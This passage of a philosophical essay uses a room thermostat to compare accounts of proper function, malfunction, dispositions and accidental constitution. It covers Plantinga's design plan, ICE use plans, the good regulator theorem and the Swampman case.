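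The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the definition of behaviour was so wide that a perfectly still object would count as behaving if other things moved around it. His best-known counterexamples, which Nahas reports, concern the goal. A clock might happen to break down at midnight on New Year's Day, or somebody might add a weight to a roulette wheel so that it always comes to rest in one place. Each would then reach a final condition with a definite correlation to something else, so by the 1943 definition each would have acquired a purpose.

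In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some irritation that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. According to Nahas, they classified the weighted wheel and the compass needle as passive things that behave purposefully. They also insisted that purpose must be recognisable from the act, not from the structure of whatever performs it. The clock would not have been a problem for them if they had relied on feedback alone, because a clock that breaks down at midnight is not correcting any error. If someone stopped it at eleven, it would do nothing to reach twelve. Taylor's examples damage the idea of a final condition more than the idea of feedback.

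But he also complained, more generally, that nobody can pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The lamp illustrates the problem. With the lamp in place, the feedback keeps the sensor at about 20 °C and the room at about 16 °C, correcting departures from both. If the goal is whatever the feedback holds steady, then the system is reaching its goal perfectly, and the people in the cold room are wrong to think that anything has failed. With welded contacts there is no feedback, so the device has no goal to miss. Cummins's account had the same problem with the heart that cannot pump, because losing the capacity meant losing the function.

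The 1943 article even contains an example that supports Taylor. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light but overcorrects, swinging further each time until it misses the light, much as a patient with a damaged cerebellum spills a glass of water on its way to the mouth. We can say that the machine *misses* only if we know what it was supposed to hit, and it never gets there. Rosenblueth and colleagues tell us the target when they say that somebody designed the machine to hit the light. We can learn from feedback which quantities a device regulates, but not which of them matters, or that a device which has stopped regulating ought to start again.

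### The designer's plan

If an account of proper function has to refer to designers anyway, it may as well do so openly. In *Warrant*, Alvin Plantinga defends a theory of knowledge that depends on our faculties working properly. To explain proper working, he introduces the *design plan*, the way a thing is supposed to work when nothing is wrong with it. He thinks evolution might supply such a plan, but his central cases have a conscious designer. One of them is a car's thermostat, which should open when the coolant reaches 200 °F (about 93 °C).

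For Plantinga, a design plan is a set of triples, each made up of a circumstance, a response and a purpose. In one triple for the room thermostat, the sensor cools to 19.5 °C and the contacts close in order to warm the room. In another, the sensor warms to 20.5 °C and the contacts open in order to stop the room overheating. Welded contacts cannot open, so a thermostat that has them is as broken when it is −10 °C outside as when it is 0 °C, even though at −10 °C the room never gets warm enough for them to need to open. On the coldest night, the sound thermostat gives every response the plan calls for.

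The plan covers only some of the circumstances a thing could meet. Plantinga contrasts it with the *max plan*, which describes how the thing will in fact respond in a far wider range of circumstances, including when it is damaged. A self-sealing tyre is supposed to seal itself when a nail punctures it, but its plan includes no response to being blown up by a bomb. Similarly, only the max plan covers what a thermostat does when its contacts are welded together or the house is on fire. The same is true of by-products. Plantinga imagines building a refrigerator that squawks when a screwdriver touches a certain wire. The squawk results from the way he built it, but it is neither part of the plan nor a malfunction.

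Plantinga also distinguishes a thing's immediate function from more remote ones, which helps with the lamp. The thermostat's immediate function is to open and close its contacts at the right sensor temperatures, and it does this. Its more remote function is to keep the room at the set point, and it fails to do this because the sensor is no longer at the room's temperature. Because each triple in the design plan includes a purpose, the plan gives us a reason to rank the room above the sensor, which the feedback account did not.

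In some triples, the circumstance is a fault elsewhere. Plantinga's example is a fever, which is an abnormal body temperature but is what should happen during an infection. Similarly, many heating systems have a cut-out that stops the heater if the house gets dangerously hot. If the thermostat's contacts weld together and the weather turns mild, the thermostat can't turn the heater off, so the cut-out may work properly for the first time.

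A device can follow its plan exactly and still do its job badly. Plantinga describes a refrigerator that was meant to stay at 33 °F but, because its designer was incompetent, varies between 70 °F and 85 °F, and an aircraft deicer that never removes any ice and sometimes adds a little. Both work exactly as designed. He says that they work properly in one way and not in another, and that a thing works properly in the fullest sense only if it both follows its plan and achieves its purpose. He doesn't treat the two conditions quite equally. A radio that only hums isn't working properly, even if it was built precisely to plan. If a small rock falls on a radio and happens to improve the reception, he thinks it unclear whether the radio is malfunctioning, but he is somewhat inclined to say that it works.

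In applying that view, it seems better to ask whether the plan achieves its purpose in the circumstances the designer planned for. The deicer never removes ice in those circumstances, whereas this thermostat keeps the room at 20 °C in all weather down to −10 °C. By this test, a room at 15 °C on the cold night is a failure to achieve the purpose, but it does not show that the thermostat falls short of working properly in the fullest sense. If winters at −15 °C are common in the area, the poor design is in the heating system, and the person responsible is whoever chose a 6 kW heater.

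### The plan for using it

A designer's intention is not enough to give a thing a function. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. His intention does not give the pile of matchsticks the function of flying into space, because matchsticks could never do that. There has to be some evidence that things of this type can do what people say they are for.

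Evidence about what an artefact can do isn't enough to establish its function either. De Ridder is arguing against Peter Kroes, who wanted to explain an artefact's function from its structure. The Newcomen steam engine, which eighteenth-century mine owners used to drive pumps, could also tear things apart, and an electric guitar can smash loudspeakers. Someone who wanted to do these things could rationally use either object that way, but nobody thinks guitars are for smashing loudspeakers. Likewise, a complete description of the thermostat's metal strip and contacts would explain how it can regulate a room's temperature, but wouldn't show whether it is supposed to.

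De Ridder therefore separates the question of what entitles people to ascribe a function to a thing from the question of how the thing performs it. For the first he uses Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas's ICE theory (short for its intentional, causal-role and evolutionary elements). Houkes and Vermaas start from a *use plan*, a series of actions, some of them involving the artefact, by which a person can reach a goal. Roughly, someone may ascribe a function to an artefact if two conditions hold. The first is that they can justify believing that the artefact has the capacity in question and that this capacity helps the plan to succeed. The second is that the people who devised the plan chose the artefact for that capacity and passed the plan on to others.

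The use plan for a room thermostat is to fix it to an inside wall away from anything hot, connect it to a heater of suitable power, turn the dial to the temperature you want, and leave it alone. Whoever put the lamp under the sensor departed from this plan, so the cold room is not a failure of the thermostat. On the −15 °C night, the person who chose the heater either departed from the plan or relied on a false belief about local winters. The plan also gives two people a part in setting the standard for the thermostat. The manufacturer decides that it should hold whatever temperature the dial shows, and the owner decides that tonight this means 20 °C.

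On De Ridder's account, the welded thermostat keeps its function, even though nobody who knows about the weld can justify believing that it is able to switch. He asks for evidence only about normal examples of the type, so a broken television is still a television and a worn-out bulb is still for giving light. He adds that even when a thing cannot do its job, we can still explain how its parts *would* have worked together if it had been in order. An electrician needs that explanation to find the fault.

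Functions can change under this theory, but not at one person's whim. For De Ridder, a function comes from the justified beliefs, intentions and communications of a competent designer, or from those of users whose new way of using the thing has gradually become standard. If a landlord hides a lamp under the thermostat to save fuel, his plan works, but it does not make deceiving tenants the function of thermostats. The theory gives no exact number of users at which a trick becomes a standard use. Probably no theory could, and the vagueness matters little in a case as clear as this one.

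### The observer's good set

The most recent answer is more mathematical, and its standard comes from whoever is studying the system. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) revisit a 1970 claim by Roger Conant and the cyberneticist Ross Ashby that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The original theorem did not quite show this, and many simple devices regulate things without any apparent model. In the new version, an observer can always *interpret* a good regulator as having a model, though the model may be trivial.

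To see what "good" means here, let *x* be the state of the thermostat (contacts open or closed) and *y* the state of everything around it, including the room and the weather. Each pair (*x*, *y*) leads to a definite next pair. The observer chooses a *good set* G, made up of the pairs that are acceptable. Virgo and colleagues use a thermostat as an illustration, with a good set containing every state in which the temperature is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The device is a good regulator if there is a *regulating set* R that meets three conditions:

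1. R contains at least one pair.
2. Every pair in R is also in G.
3. Every pair in R leads to another pair in R.

A system that starts in R can therefore never leave G. When it is always 0 °C outside, the pairs in which the room is inside the switching band form such a set, apart from a small overshoot, and the sound thermostat is a good regulator.

In the other situations, whether a device meets the definition has little to do with whether it is in working order. If it is always −15 °C outside, the room ends up at 15 °C from any starting point, so there is no regulating set and the sound thermostat is not a good regulator. If it is always −10 °C, the welded thermostat draws any room between 19 °C and 25 °C towards 20 °C, so the broken device is a good regulator. Under this definition, a good regulator is a device that is guaranteed to succeed in a given environment. The definition can also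 pick out devices that work properly, if the observer chooses the right environment. If the outside temperature can vary anywhere between −10 °C and 15 °C, the sound thermostat passes and the welded one fails in the first mild spell. Virgo and colleagues allow this choice, since the environment in the theorem need not be the one the device is actually in. But the observer has then chosen the normal conditions as well as the goal.

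The theorem turns the regulating set, R, into a description of beliefs. When the thermostat is in state *x*, the observer treats it as "believing" that its surroundings are in one of the states that R pairs with *x*. Virgo and colleagues prove that a device is a good regulator exactly when these beliefs update consistently as readings come in and always imply that the goal is met. Whether its contacts are open or closed, the thermostat at 0 °C is assigned practically the same belief, that the room is somewhere in the switching band. A welded thermostat has only one state, like the doorstop they give as an example of a trivial model. They don't recommend taking the doorstop's beliefs seriously, and the theorem does not by itself make a thermostat an agent in any demanding sense.

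Virgo and colleagues say that the observer sets the standard by imposing a good set, which is not a physical property of the system. The good set is part of a specification if the observer designed the device, and a biologist can treat it as a convenient fiction that stands in for what is known or guessed about an organism's evolutionary history. The landlord with the hidden lamp could choose 15 °C to 17 °C, and the thermostat would then regulate well by his good set but not by the tenant's. The mathematics doesn't favour the tenant's choice, so she would have to appeal to the installation instructions and to what people generally use thermostats for, which are facts about plans. So the theorem doesn't really compete with the accounts of Plantinga or of Houkes and Vermaas. It states precisely what follows once somebody has chosen a standard, but something like their accounts is needed to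 explain why some choices are better than others.

### What "bad" means when said of a thermostat

If a tenant's room is stuck at 16 °C because there is a lamp under the thermostat, she would be wrong to call the thermostat bad. But the sensor may instead have drifted with age and now respond as if the room were 4 degrees warmer than it is. That is a fault, and another thermostat of the same model would fix the problem. Or the manufacturer may have put a warm transformer next to the sensor, so that every new unit of the model is wrong by 4 degrees. Then the tenant's thermostat has no fault in the sense of a departure from its plan, but its design is poor, like the deicer's. Replacing the thermostat with another of the same model would waste money.

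In either case, the claim that the thermostat *ought* to keep the room at 20 °C rests on what its makers and users justifiably planned. It usually gives somebody a reason to do something, such as repair the unit or complain to the manufacturer. It is not a prediction, since an electrician who has seen the weld expects the contacts to stay closed and still says that they ought to open. De Ridder contrasts this with physics, where someone might say that photons "ought" to behave as particles and mean only that past experience leads one to expect it. The claim also doesn't imply that the thermostat has a duty. A sceptic like Davies, who denies that hearts ought to do anything, could accept all this about thermostats, because the purposes belong to people.

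A thermostat can also be well designed and in working order but still be bad *for* someone. A one-degree swing goes unnoticed in a living room but would ruin an experiment that has to stay within a tenth of a degree. The person running the experiment has a good reason not to use this thermostat because of her own needs, even though it has no defect. A broken thermostat can likewise be good for someone. Suppose the contacts of a cabin's thermostat have welded shut, so the heater never turns off. If it stays at −10 °C outside all winter, the constant heat can keep the room at 20 °C until spring.

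## The thermostat that works by chance: accidental and stable constitution

The cabin with the welded contacts is warm by accident, since its thermostat no longer responds to anything. A thermostat can respond correctly to every change in temperature and still depend on an accident, if the part that makes it work is there only by luck. "Accident" can describe how a device gets the right result, how its internal arrangement came about, or how that arrangement stays in place. Any one of these can be accidental without the other two.

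In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book II, chapter 4), Aristotle holds that people become just by doing just acts, yet he recognizes that anyone who does just acts must, it seems, already be just. He begins his answer by pointing out that someone may produce something grammatical "by chance or at the suggestion of another", and that this doesn't make him a grammarian. A grammarian also does it grammatically, which for Aristotle means in accordance with the grammatical knowledge in himself.

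A man who knows no Greek could produce a correct Greek sentence by making noises at random, which would be an accidental success. If he instead repeats what a Greek friend whispers to him, the sentence is correct because his friend knows Greek, and the next one will probably be correct too. He still doesn't know Greek himself, so a correct result doesn't always show ability, even when it isn't due to chance.

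A stopped clock is like the man making random noises. It shows the right time twice a day, but its hands would be in the same place whatever the time was. A clock that is always five minutes slow is never right, but it is much more useful because its hands move with the time and its owner can allow for the error.

### A loose chip in a broken wire

Suppose a wire inside a room thermostat has snapped, but a loose chip of metal has happened to fall across the gap, so current still flows when the contacts close. The house and its 6 kW heater are the same as before, but this thermostat has a switching band of only half a degree. When it is 5 °C outside, the heater runs for 20 minutes and then stays off for 20, so the contacts switch 72 times a day. Each switch shakes the chip and has a 1% chance of knocking it out.

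If the clicks are independent, the chip stays in place through *n* switchings with probability 0.99ⁿ. That probability is 0.49 for a day (72 switchings) and 0.006 for a week (504 switchings). The chip is more likely than not to have fallen out by the 69th switching, after about 23 hours. Once it falls out, the heater stays off, and ten hours later the room is at about 10.5 °C.

By contrast, a soldered joint that fails once in a million switchings has a 0.97 probability of surviving a year of the same weather, which involves 26,280 switchings. The table also includes a mediocre joint for comparison.

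| Chance of failure at each switching | Survives a day | Survives a week | Survives a year | Survives ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (loose chip) | 0.49 | 0.006 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 (mediocre joint) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.07 | Practically 0 |
| 1 in a million (sound joint) | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

While the chip is in place, nobody could distinguish this thermostat from a sound one by watching the room. Turning down the dial would expose welded contacts at once, but here it only gives the chip one more chance to fall out. A long trial is more useful. Suppose an owner initially thinks a loose chip and a sound joint are equally likely. After one day of correct working, she should put the probability of a loose chip at about a third, and after a week at about 0.6%. But if the chip is there, the week hasn't made it any firmer, and it still has only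 a 0.49 chance of lasting another day.

How long the chip lasts also depends on the weather, because switching shakes it. On a night at −15 °C the contacts stay closed and nothing shakes the chip, so it may well last until the thaw.

Competences need not be infallible, as Gómez-Alonso notes in *Against a Nomic Virtue Epistemology* (2016) when discussing Sosa. An archer who hit the target 99 times in 100 would be superb. But the seriousness of a 1% risk depends greatly on what happens after a failure. A thermostat that skipped 1% of its switchings at random and tried again a minute later would skip about five a week, and each time the room would drift by about 0.025 °C, which nobody would notice. The archer's misses are similar, because her next shot is as good as ever, whereas the thermostat whose chip falls out loses its ability altogether.

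### Is it working properly today?

One reason to say yes is that the heater comes on *because* the room has cooled. The cooling closes the contacts, and current flows through the chip. This is unlike the stopped clock, whose reading has nothing to do with the time. Sosa's hunter made an apt shot although he had drunk almost enough to destroy his skill, and the thermostat seems similar. An ability can be real without lasting. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, points out that dispositions come and go, and that glassblowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. Until they do, it is as fragile as any other new joint, even if they are about to start.

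An electrician who opened the case would disagree and say that the thermostat has been broken since the wire snapped. The use plan for a room thermostat includes leaving it alone, so its job is to keep the room near the set point for months without anyone's attention. A device with a 0.6% chance of lasting the week can't do that job, even if every response so far has been correct. Graham similarly held that the function of hearts is to pump *reliably*.

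Aristotle gives some support to each side. He requires a just act to come from "a firm and unchangeable character", but he does not require this of the arts, because the goodness of their products lies in the products themselves. A room is just as warm with a chip in the circuit as with solder, which suggests that a thermostat belongs with the arts. But two chapters later he writes that an excellence both puts a thing in good condition and makes it do its work well, as the excellence of the eye makes both the eye and its seeing good. The chip makes the thermostat do its work well but does not put it in good condition.

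Both answers can be right if one is about today's performance, which is proper and even apt, and the other is about the device, which is defective. The device isn't malfunctioning, because nothing has failed yet. The room is warm this morning because the thermostat switched the heater on when it should have. But if the owner wants to go away for the weekend, she needs to know about the defect, since the chip has less than one chance in four of lasting two days.

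This leaves a harder disagreement about whether a device really has an ability that using it may destroy.

### Finks, masks and mimics

When we judge a system by what it would do in its normal conditions, we treat its ability as a disposition. The obvious way to define a disposition is with a conditional. For example, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if somebody struck it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all explicitly endorsed this simple analysis. Other philosophers have since found several kinds of counterexample, which are easy to construct using a thermostat.

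The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined an *electro-fink*, a device that makes a dead wire live the moment a conductor touches it. On its reverse cycle, it makes a live wire dead. The wire is then live as long as nobody touches it, but it would not conduct if somebody did. Lewis observes that a fast circuit-breaker could perform the reverse cycle if the effect takes some time, as delivering enough current to electrocute someone does. He calls a disposition *finkish* if it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it.

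A landlord could watch a sound thermostat through a camera and, when its contacts close, pull a thread that yanks out one of the wires. The heater runs for a second and stops. The thermostat has shown that it could start the heater, but it lost the ability to warm the room before it could show that too. Lewis similarly imagines a sorcerer who guards a fragile glass, ready to change it with a spell if anyone strikes it. Until then, the glass is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line. Lewis argues that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, so the guarded glass must be fragile too. By the same reasoning, the landlord's thermostat is sound until he pulls the thread.

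With the loose chip, the threat comes from inside the device. Suppose the click dislodged the chip every time, so that the heater never ran for more than a moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute about cases like this. Sungho Choi imagines a thing with the microstructure of a fragile glass and an internal property that would make it lose that microstructure if struck. He denies that the thing is fragile. He thinks shapes are different, because a triangle that would turn into a rectangle when someone started counting its corners is still a triangle. Several philosophers reject this contrast. Lewis also thinks, though he doesn't insist, that a thing can have a disposition that its own nature would remove when tested.

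Choi's contrast fits the thermostat well. Before the click, there is an unbroken path of metal through the device, just as the triangle has three corners. But this doesn't mean the device can heat the room. If a thermostat broke its own circuit every time the room got cold, its owner would say that it couldn't. With a 1% risk at each click, the device nearly always does what it should, so the example leaves more room for both views. Losing an ability in use also isn't always a sign of a fault, since a fuse is supposed to stop carrying current when too much flows through it.

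A *mask* blocks the display of a disposition without removing it. The usual example is a fragile glass that would not break if struck because it is wrapped in packing material. An unplugged heater could mask a thermostat's disposition. The contacts close and no heat comes, but the thermostat needs no repair. A mask can also be internal. Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, treats drunkenness as masking a person's more stable ability, and a film of dust on the contacts could do the same to a thermostat.

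Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by arguing that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without the packing. A more common approach is to build standard conditions into the definition of fragility. Critics reply that this may make the definition empty, because it could amount to saying that the glass would break unless it didn't. The objection is serious for glass but less so for thermostats. A thermostat's use plan requires a heater of suitable power and no lamp under the sensor, and anyone can check those conditions without first finding out whether the room gets warm.

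A *mimic* is an outside factor that produces the right response in a thing that lacks the disposition. In an example of Lewis's, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a person called the Hater of Styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it seems wrong to say that it is disposed to break. Now suppose that the chip has fallen out of the thermostat. The contacts still click, and a caretaker who hears them turns the heater on and off by hand. The room stays near 20 °C in changing weather, and the heater stops when someone turns down the dial. The device therefore passes the test that exposes welded contacts, although its circuit is broken and the heating depends on the caretaker hearing the clicks.

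Lewis's answer to the styrofoam case is that a fragile thing must break through a direct and standard process, which doesn't include the Hater's intervention. A thermostat's standard process is a current through its own circuit. This doesn't include the caretaker's hand on the heater, but it arguably includes the loose chip, because the chip carries the current where the wire used to. So the chip is not a mimic while it stays in place. If the caretaker instead pressed the broken ends of the wire together each time he heard a click, the thermostat would gain a working circuit just in time, which Lewis would call a finkish *lack* of an ability.

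### How much stability is enough

Every joint fails eventually. Even the sound one has a 23% chance of failing within ten years, but nobody would say it is holding today by luck. Accidental and stable constitutions therefore seem to differ largely in degree, and some criterion has to determine where the line between them falls.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's account of dispositions, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows for degrees. On their account, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. Each case is a complete scenario that settles everything causally relevant, and the context helps to fix which proportion is suitable. The packed glass counts as fragile because it would break in enough of the other cases. If the stimulus is that the room cools once, the thermostat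 with the loose chip turns the heater on in about 99 cases out of 100. If the stimulus is that somebody relies on it for a week, it lasts in about 6 cases out of 1,000. So it is disposed to respond to a cold room, but it lacks the disposition the electrician was asking about, which is to keep the house warm for a week.

The account is weak because a glass can be struck in infinitely many ways, and it is unclear what a proportion of them would be. The chip example avoids this problem only by assuming a probability of 1%. In a real house, somebody would have to decide how much weight to give to slammed doors, small earthquakes and children with screwdrivers. Some of this is easy to decide. A thermostat should withstand its own clicks and the closing of the front door, but failing in a house fire doesn't count against it, just as missing in a storm doesn't count against the archer's skill. Gómez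 Alonso holds that the degree of an ability shows only across a wide range of cases. Two people can be equally disposed to get angry in one situation although only one is irascible. Similarly, two thermostats can respond equally well on one cold morning although only one will keep working all winter.

How long a device must last depends on its job. A match has to work once, while an airbag has to stay ready for years and then work once. The mediocre joint in the table would be a bad choice for a household thermostat, since it has only a 7% chance of surviving a year. Its 96% chance of surviving five days might be good enough for an experiment of that length.

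An ability can be stable even if the part it depends on does not last. Lewis describes a glass that, when struck, would lose the structure that makes it fragile and immediately gain another that also makes it fragile. The glass would still break, but because of the new structure. Similarly, a thermostat could have a spare wire on a spring that closes the gap whenever the main wire breaks, so its ability would survive the loss of the part it had depended on. The ability would also survive if a second loose chip happened to drop into the gap just as the first fell out, but only by another accident. To be stable, an ability has to be likely to last because of how the device is built. Lasting a long time isn't enough, because a loose chip could stay in place for a month by luck.

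### A chip that has fused in place

Now suppose a surge of current melts the edges of the loose chip and fuses it to both ends of the wire. The new joint is as strong as solder and fails once in a million switchings. The thermostat's constitution is now stable, even though it came about through two accidents, the fall of the chip and the surge, because the joint no longer depends on luck to stay in place.

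The opposite can happen when a repairer in a hurry deliberately wedges a scrap of foil into the gap, leaving it as loose as the chip used to be. The foil is there on purpose, but it will last the week only by luck. The owner should have the foil replaced today, and she can probably leave the fused chip alone.

Gómez-Alonso makes a similar separation for archers: the archer's skill explains a successful shot, not how the archer acquired it. Origin may matter to a thing's proper function, but the heater comes on because the circuit is complete, and a fused chip completes it as well as solder does. Origin can still be useful evidence about stability. Manufacturers know from experience how long solder lasts, whereas nobody chose the chip for its strength, so the owner has good reason to ask an electrician to tug at the chip. If it holds as firmly as a soldered joint, its history gives the owner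 no further reason to expect it to fail.

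## The lucky brain lesion and the duplicate made by lightning: does history matter?

If a chip of metal bridges a broken wire in a thermostat and is firmly fused in place, the circuit works no matter how the chip got there. History may matter for knowledge, though. Some philosophers hold that a belief can come from a process that never goes wrong and still fall short of knowledge, because of how the believer came to have that process.

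### Sam's lesion

The best-known case is Plantinga's, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism*. Sam has a brain lesion that causes various beliefs in him. Most are false, but one is that he has a brain lesion. The process behind this belief is much more reliable than eyesight. It cannot go wrong, because it happens only in people who have a lesion. But if Sam has had no scan and no symptoms, he doesn't know that he has a lesion; his belief just happens to be about its own cause.

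Sam's case is a problem for *reliabilism*, roughly the view that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that reliably leads to the truth. In an older example, a forest ranger who can no longer hear his wind chimes hallucinates them just when the wind happens to be blowing. He believes truly that it is windy, but he doesn't know it. A reliabilist can explain why, since hallucinated chimes are a poor guide to the wind, but that explanation is not available for Sam.

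Plantinga uses *warrant* for whatever makes the difference between knowledge and merely true belief. He thinks Sam's belief lacks warrant because it comes from damage to his brain and not from any part of the brain doing its job. *Proper functionalism* about knowledge is the view that a belief has warrant only if faculties such as sight, memory or reasoning produce it while working properly. Plantinga's version has four main conditions:

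1. The faculties that produce the belief are working properly.
2. Their purpose in doing so is to produce true beliefs.
3. Their design plan (the way they are supposed to work) is a good one, so that beliefs formed according to it, in suitable surroundings, are very probably true.
4. The believer is in surroundings of the kind the design plan is for.

Sam fails the first condition. Boyce and Moon illustrate the second in *An Explanationist Defense of Proper Functionalism* with a parent at a basketball game who is sure that somebody fouled his daughter. Nobody else could see clearly enough to tell, but he happens to be right. His brain is working properly, since parents' brains probably work that way, but the bias that produced his belief isn't there to judge fouls accurately. The third condition rules out faculties designed as incompetently as the deicer that adds ice.

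*Warrant* illustrates the fourth condition with a person in perfect cognitive health who wakes up on a planet near Alpha Centauri. The elephants there are invisible and give off radiation that makes people believe a trumpet is sounding nearby. Even if a trumpet were sounding nearby in a soundproof booth, her belief would be true but wouldn't be knowledge. She is like the thermostat on the −15 °C night, which needed no repair but was connected to the wrong heater for the weather.

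### Keeping the lesion out without proper function

Sam's case shows that something besides reliability is missing, but not that the missing thing is proper function. Reliabilists have other ways to exclude his belief.

Reliabilists can reply by considering the lesion's other effects. Any particular process belongs to many types, and a reliabilist has to choose the type whose reliability counts. If the type is "beliefs that this lesion causes", most of those beliefs are false, so Sam's belief doesn't come from a reliable process. This reply works for the case as described, but Plantinga (1993), in *Why We Need Proper Function*, points out that a lesion might cause only the one belief.

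The epistemologist Richard Feldman suggested sorting processes by the module, or working part of the mind, that governs them in the design plan. Presumably the lesion belongs to no module. Plantinga objects that a generally reliable module can still malfunction. If he drinks too much vodka and sees pink rats crawling over his bed, his belief in the rats comes from his eyesight but has no warrant. Also, Feldman defines his types by reference to a design plan, so a reliabilist who adopts them has already accepted much of what Plantinga wanted.

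Sosa's simpler suggestion is that warrant requires a faculty, and a brain lesion isn't one. Plantinga agrees that a lesion isn't a faculty, but he thinks this is because a faculty, like memory or digestion, can work properly or improperly, and a lesion can do neither. If so, Sosa's requirement brings in proper function under another name.

That is a fair challenge, because Sosa had left the definition of a faculty for later. But a reliabilist could try to define a faculty without mentioning function, by requiring that it produce answers to a range of questions and different answers when the facts differ. Someone with good eyesight can tell red from green and a barn from a house. Sam's lesion can produce an answer to only one question, and that answer can only be yes.

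A more elaborate accident would meet that requirement. Boyce and Moon borrow Jeff Tolly's case of Liz, who suffers hard blows to the eye sockets and can afterwards distinguish twice as many shades of colour as anyone else. They consider two versions. In the first, the blows make her eyes more sensitive, and her healthy brain adapts to the extra information, as it is supposed to. Boyce and Moon accept that she can then know what shades she is seeing. In the second, the blows also rearrange the visual areas of her brain, and the new arrangement represents colours correctly only by chance. Here they deny that she knows, although she is just as reliable.

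It is much less obvious that Liz lacks knowledge than that Sam does. If she sorts paint samples correctly all day, it seems harsh to say she doesn't know which are which. Boyce and Moon admit that there are reasons to think she knows, since she would not easily go wrong about a shade. A reliabilist who still wants to deny that she knows can require that the process could not easily have *turned out* unreliable. Chance could easily have given Liz a misleading arrangement, and presumably it could have given Sam's lesion some other effect. This requirement makes history matter without appealing to functions, and Boyce and Moon don't object to it because it is compatible with their own view.

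Feldman also argues that proper function isn't necessary. His example, from the neurologist Oliver Sacks, is a pair of twins with serious cognitive damage who could see at a glance that 111 matches had fallen out of a box. Feldman thinks they knew the number because their minds departed from their design plan. Plantinga doubts that their minds were malfunctioning in this respect. Mozart could hear a complex piece in his head and write it down, and nobody calls that a malfunction. Plantinga suggests that the twins may have had a slightly different design plan. If one of them caught a high fever and afterwards usually got the number wrong, Plantinga would be inclined to say that the fever had damaged that twin's ability.

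In his reply, Plantinga is willing to infer a design plan from what the twins do well, without knowing where the plan came from. If that is allowed, it is hard to see why a thing with no history couldn't have a design plan.

### Swampman and the storm-made thermostat

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree. His body is destroyed and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and no one can tell the difference. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) quotes the story next to one from her own 1984 book, in which stray molecules come together as the reader's double. Both philosophers deny that such a double would have thoughts, Davidson because it has never met or learned about anything, and Millikan mainly because it has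 no evolutionary history.

In 1993 Sosa used Swampman to object to Plantinga. It seemed possible to him that Swampman could have warranted beliefs "not long after creation if not right away". But nobody designed Swampman and he has no ancestors, so he apparently has no design plan and cannot meet Plantinga's first condition for warrant. The objection applies to organs too. Swampman's heart pumps just as Davidson's did, but on the selection account it isn't *supposed* to pump, so it isn't working properly and wouldn't be malfunctioning if it stopped.

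Boyce and Moon describe a dilemma that the philosopher James Taylor saw for proper functionalism. If proper function requires a designer or something like natural selection, Swampman looks like a counterexample to the theory. If proper function requires neither, the theory is hardly different from reliabilism.

People have strong feelings about whether something that talks like Davidson has a mind, so it helps to consider a case that doesn't involve minds. Suppose a storm blows through an empty house and, by pure chance, leaves an exact duplicate of a factory thermostat on an inside wall, connected to the 6 kW heater. It is 0 °C outside. On the first day the contacts close and open sixteen times, and the room stays near 20 °C. Nobody knows the device is there. Later a householder moves in, sets the dial and relies on the thermostat for a year.

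Unlike the thermostat with the loose chip, this one is as stable as its factory twin, although it came about by accident. To find out whether it has a proper function, we can imagine that its contacts weld together. If it was supposed to switch the heater off, it has malfunctioned; otherwise, it has only started to behave differently.

### Can a design plan arrive by chance?

Plantinga first doubts that Swampman is possible. He says that failing to see why a being with beliefs couldn't come into existence by chance doesn't show that one could. He also can't see why there couldn't be gold with an atomic weight of 14, and little follows from that. Millikan reports a more practical doubt from biologists, who say that large molecules such as haemoglobin don't form when the right amino acids collide, because the pieces won't stick together. Neither doubt applies to a thermostat made by chance,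 which has no beliefs or haemoglobin and is merely improbable.

Plantinga's other response is that if a being with beliefs can appear by chance, it might just as well appear with a design plan. He asks whether Swampman couldn't get drunk or have a heart attack. By the same reasoning, the thermostat has a design plan on its first day, and if its contacts weld that afternoon, it is broken, as anyone who found it would probably say. But Sosa had already complained that he no longer understands what "design plan" means if one can arise without any design.

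The thermostat supports Sosa's complaint. The one made by the storm has a max plan, which covers whatever the device would do in any circumstances, including closing its contacts at 19.5 °C, melting in a fire and frightening mice with its click. In a factory thermostat, the designer's purposes mark out the switching as the plan, but nothing does so in the storm-made one. Someone who picks out the switching has borrowed the purpose from other thermostats. After a year, the thermostat has an owner whose purposes solve this problem, but then the plan comes from her and not from the storm.

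Sosa, as quoted by Graham, holds that competence "need not derive from any design, whether intentional or unintentional". On this view, the storm-made thermostat is as competent on its first day as it is a year later, because it is disposed to do whatever its factory twin would do. This is attractive because both thermostats keep their rooms warm in the same way. However, a competence is a disposition to *succeed*, which requires an aim. Swampman presumably soon has wants that could supply one, but a thermostat in an empty house does not yet have a user to give it an aim.

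Sosa could answer that people value warm rooms, and that this sets a standard for anything able to provide them. Then the device is good as a thermostat, just as driftwood might be good as an oar. But we don't say that driftwood *ought* to be good for rowing, or that it is defective if it isn't. If the storm had left a device with its contacts already welded, we could call it useless as a thermostat on Sosa's view. It is harder to see what would make it a broken thermostat rather than scrap metal.

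### Accepting the result

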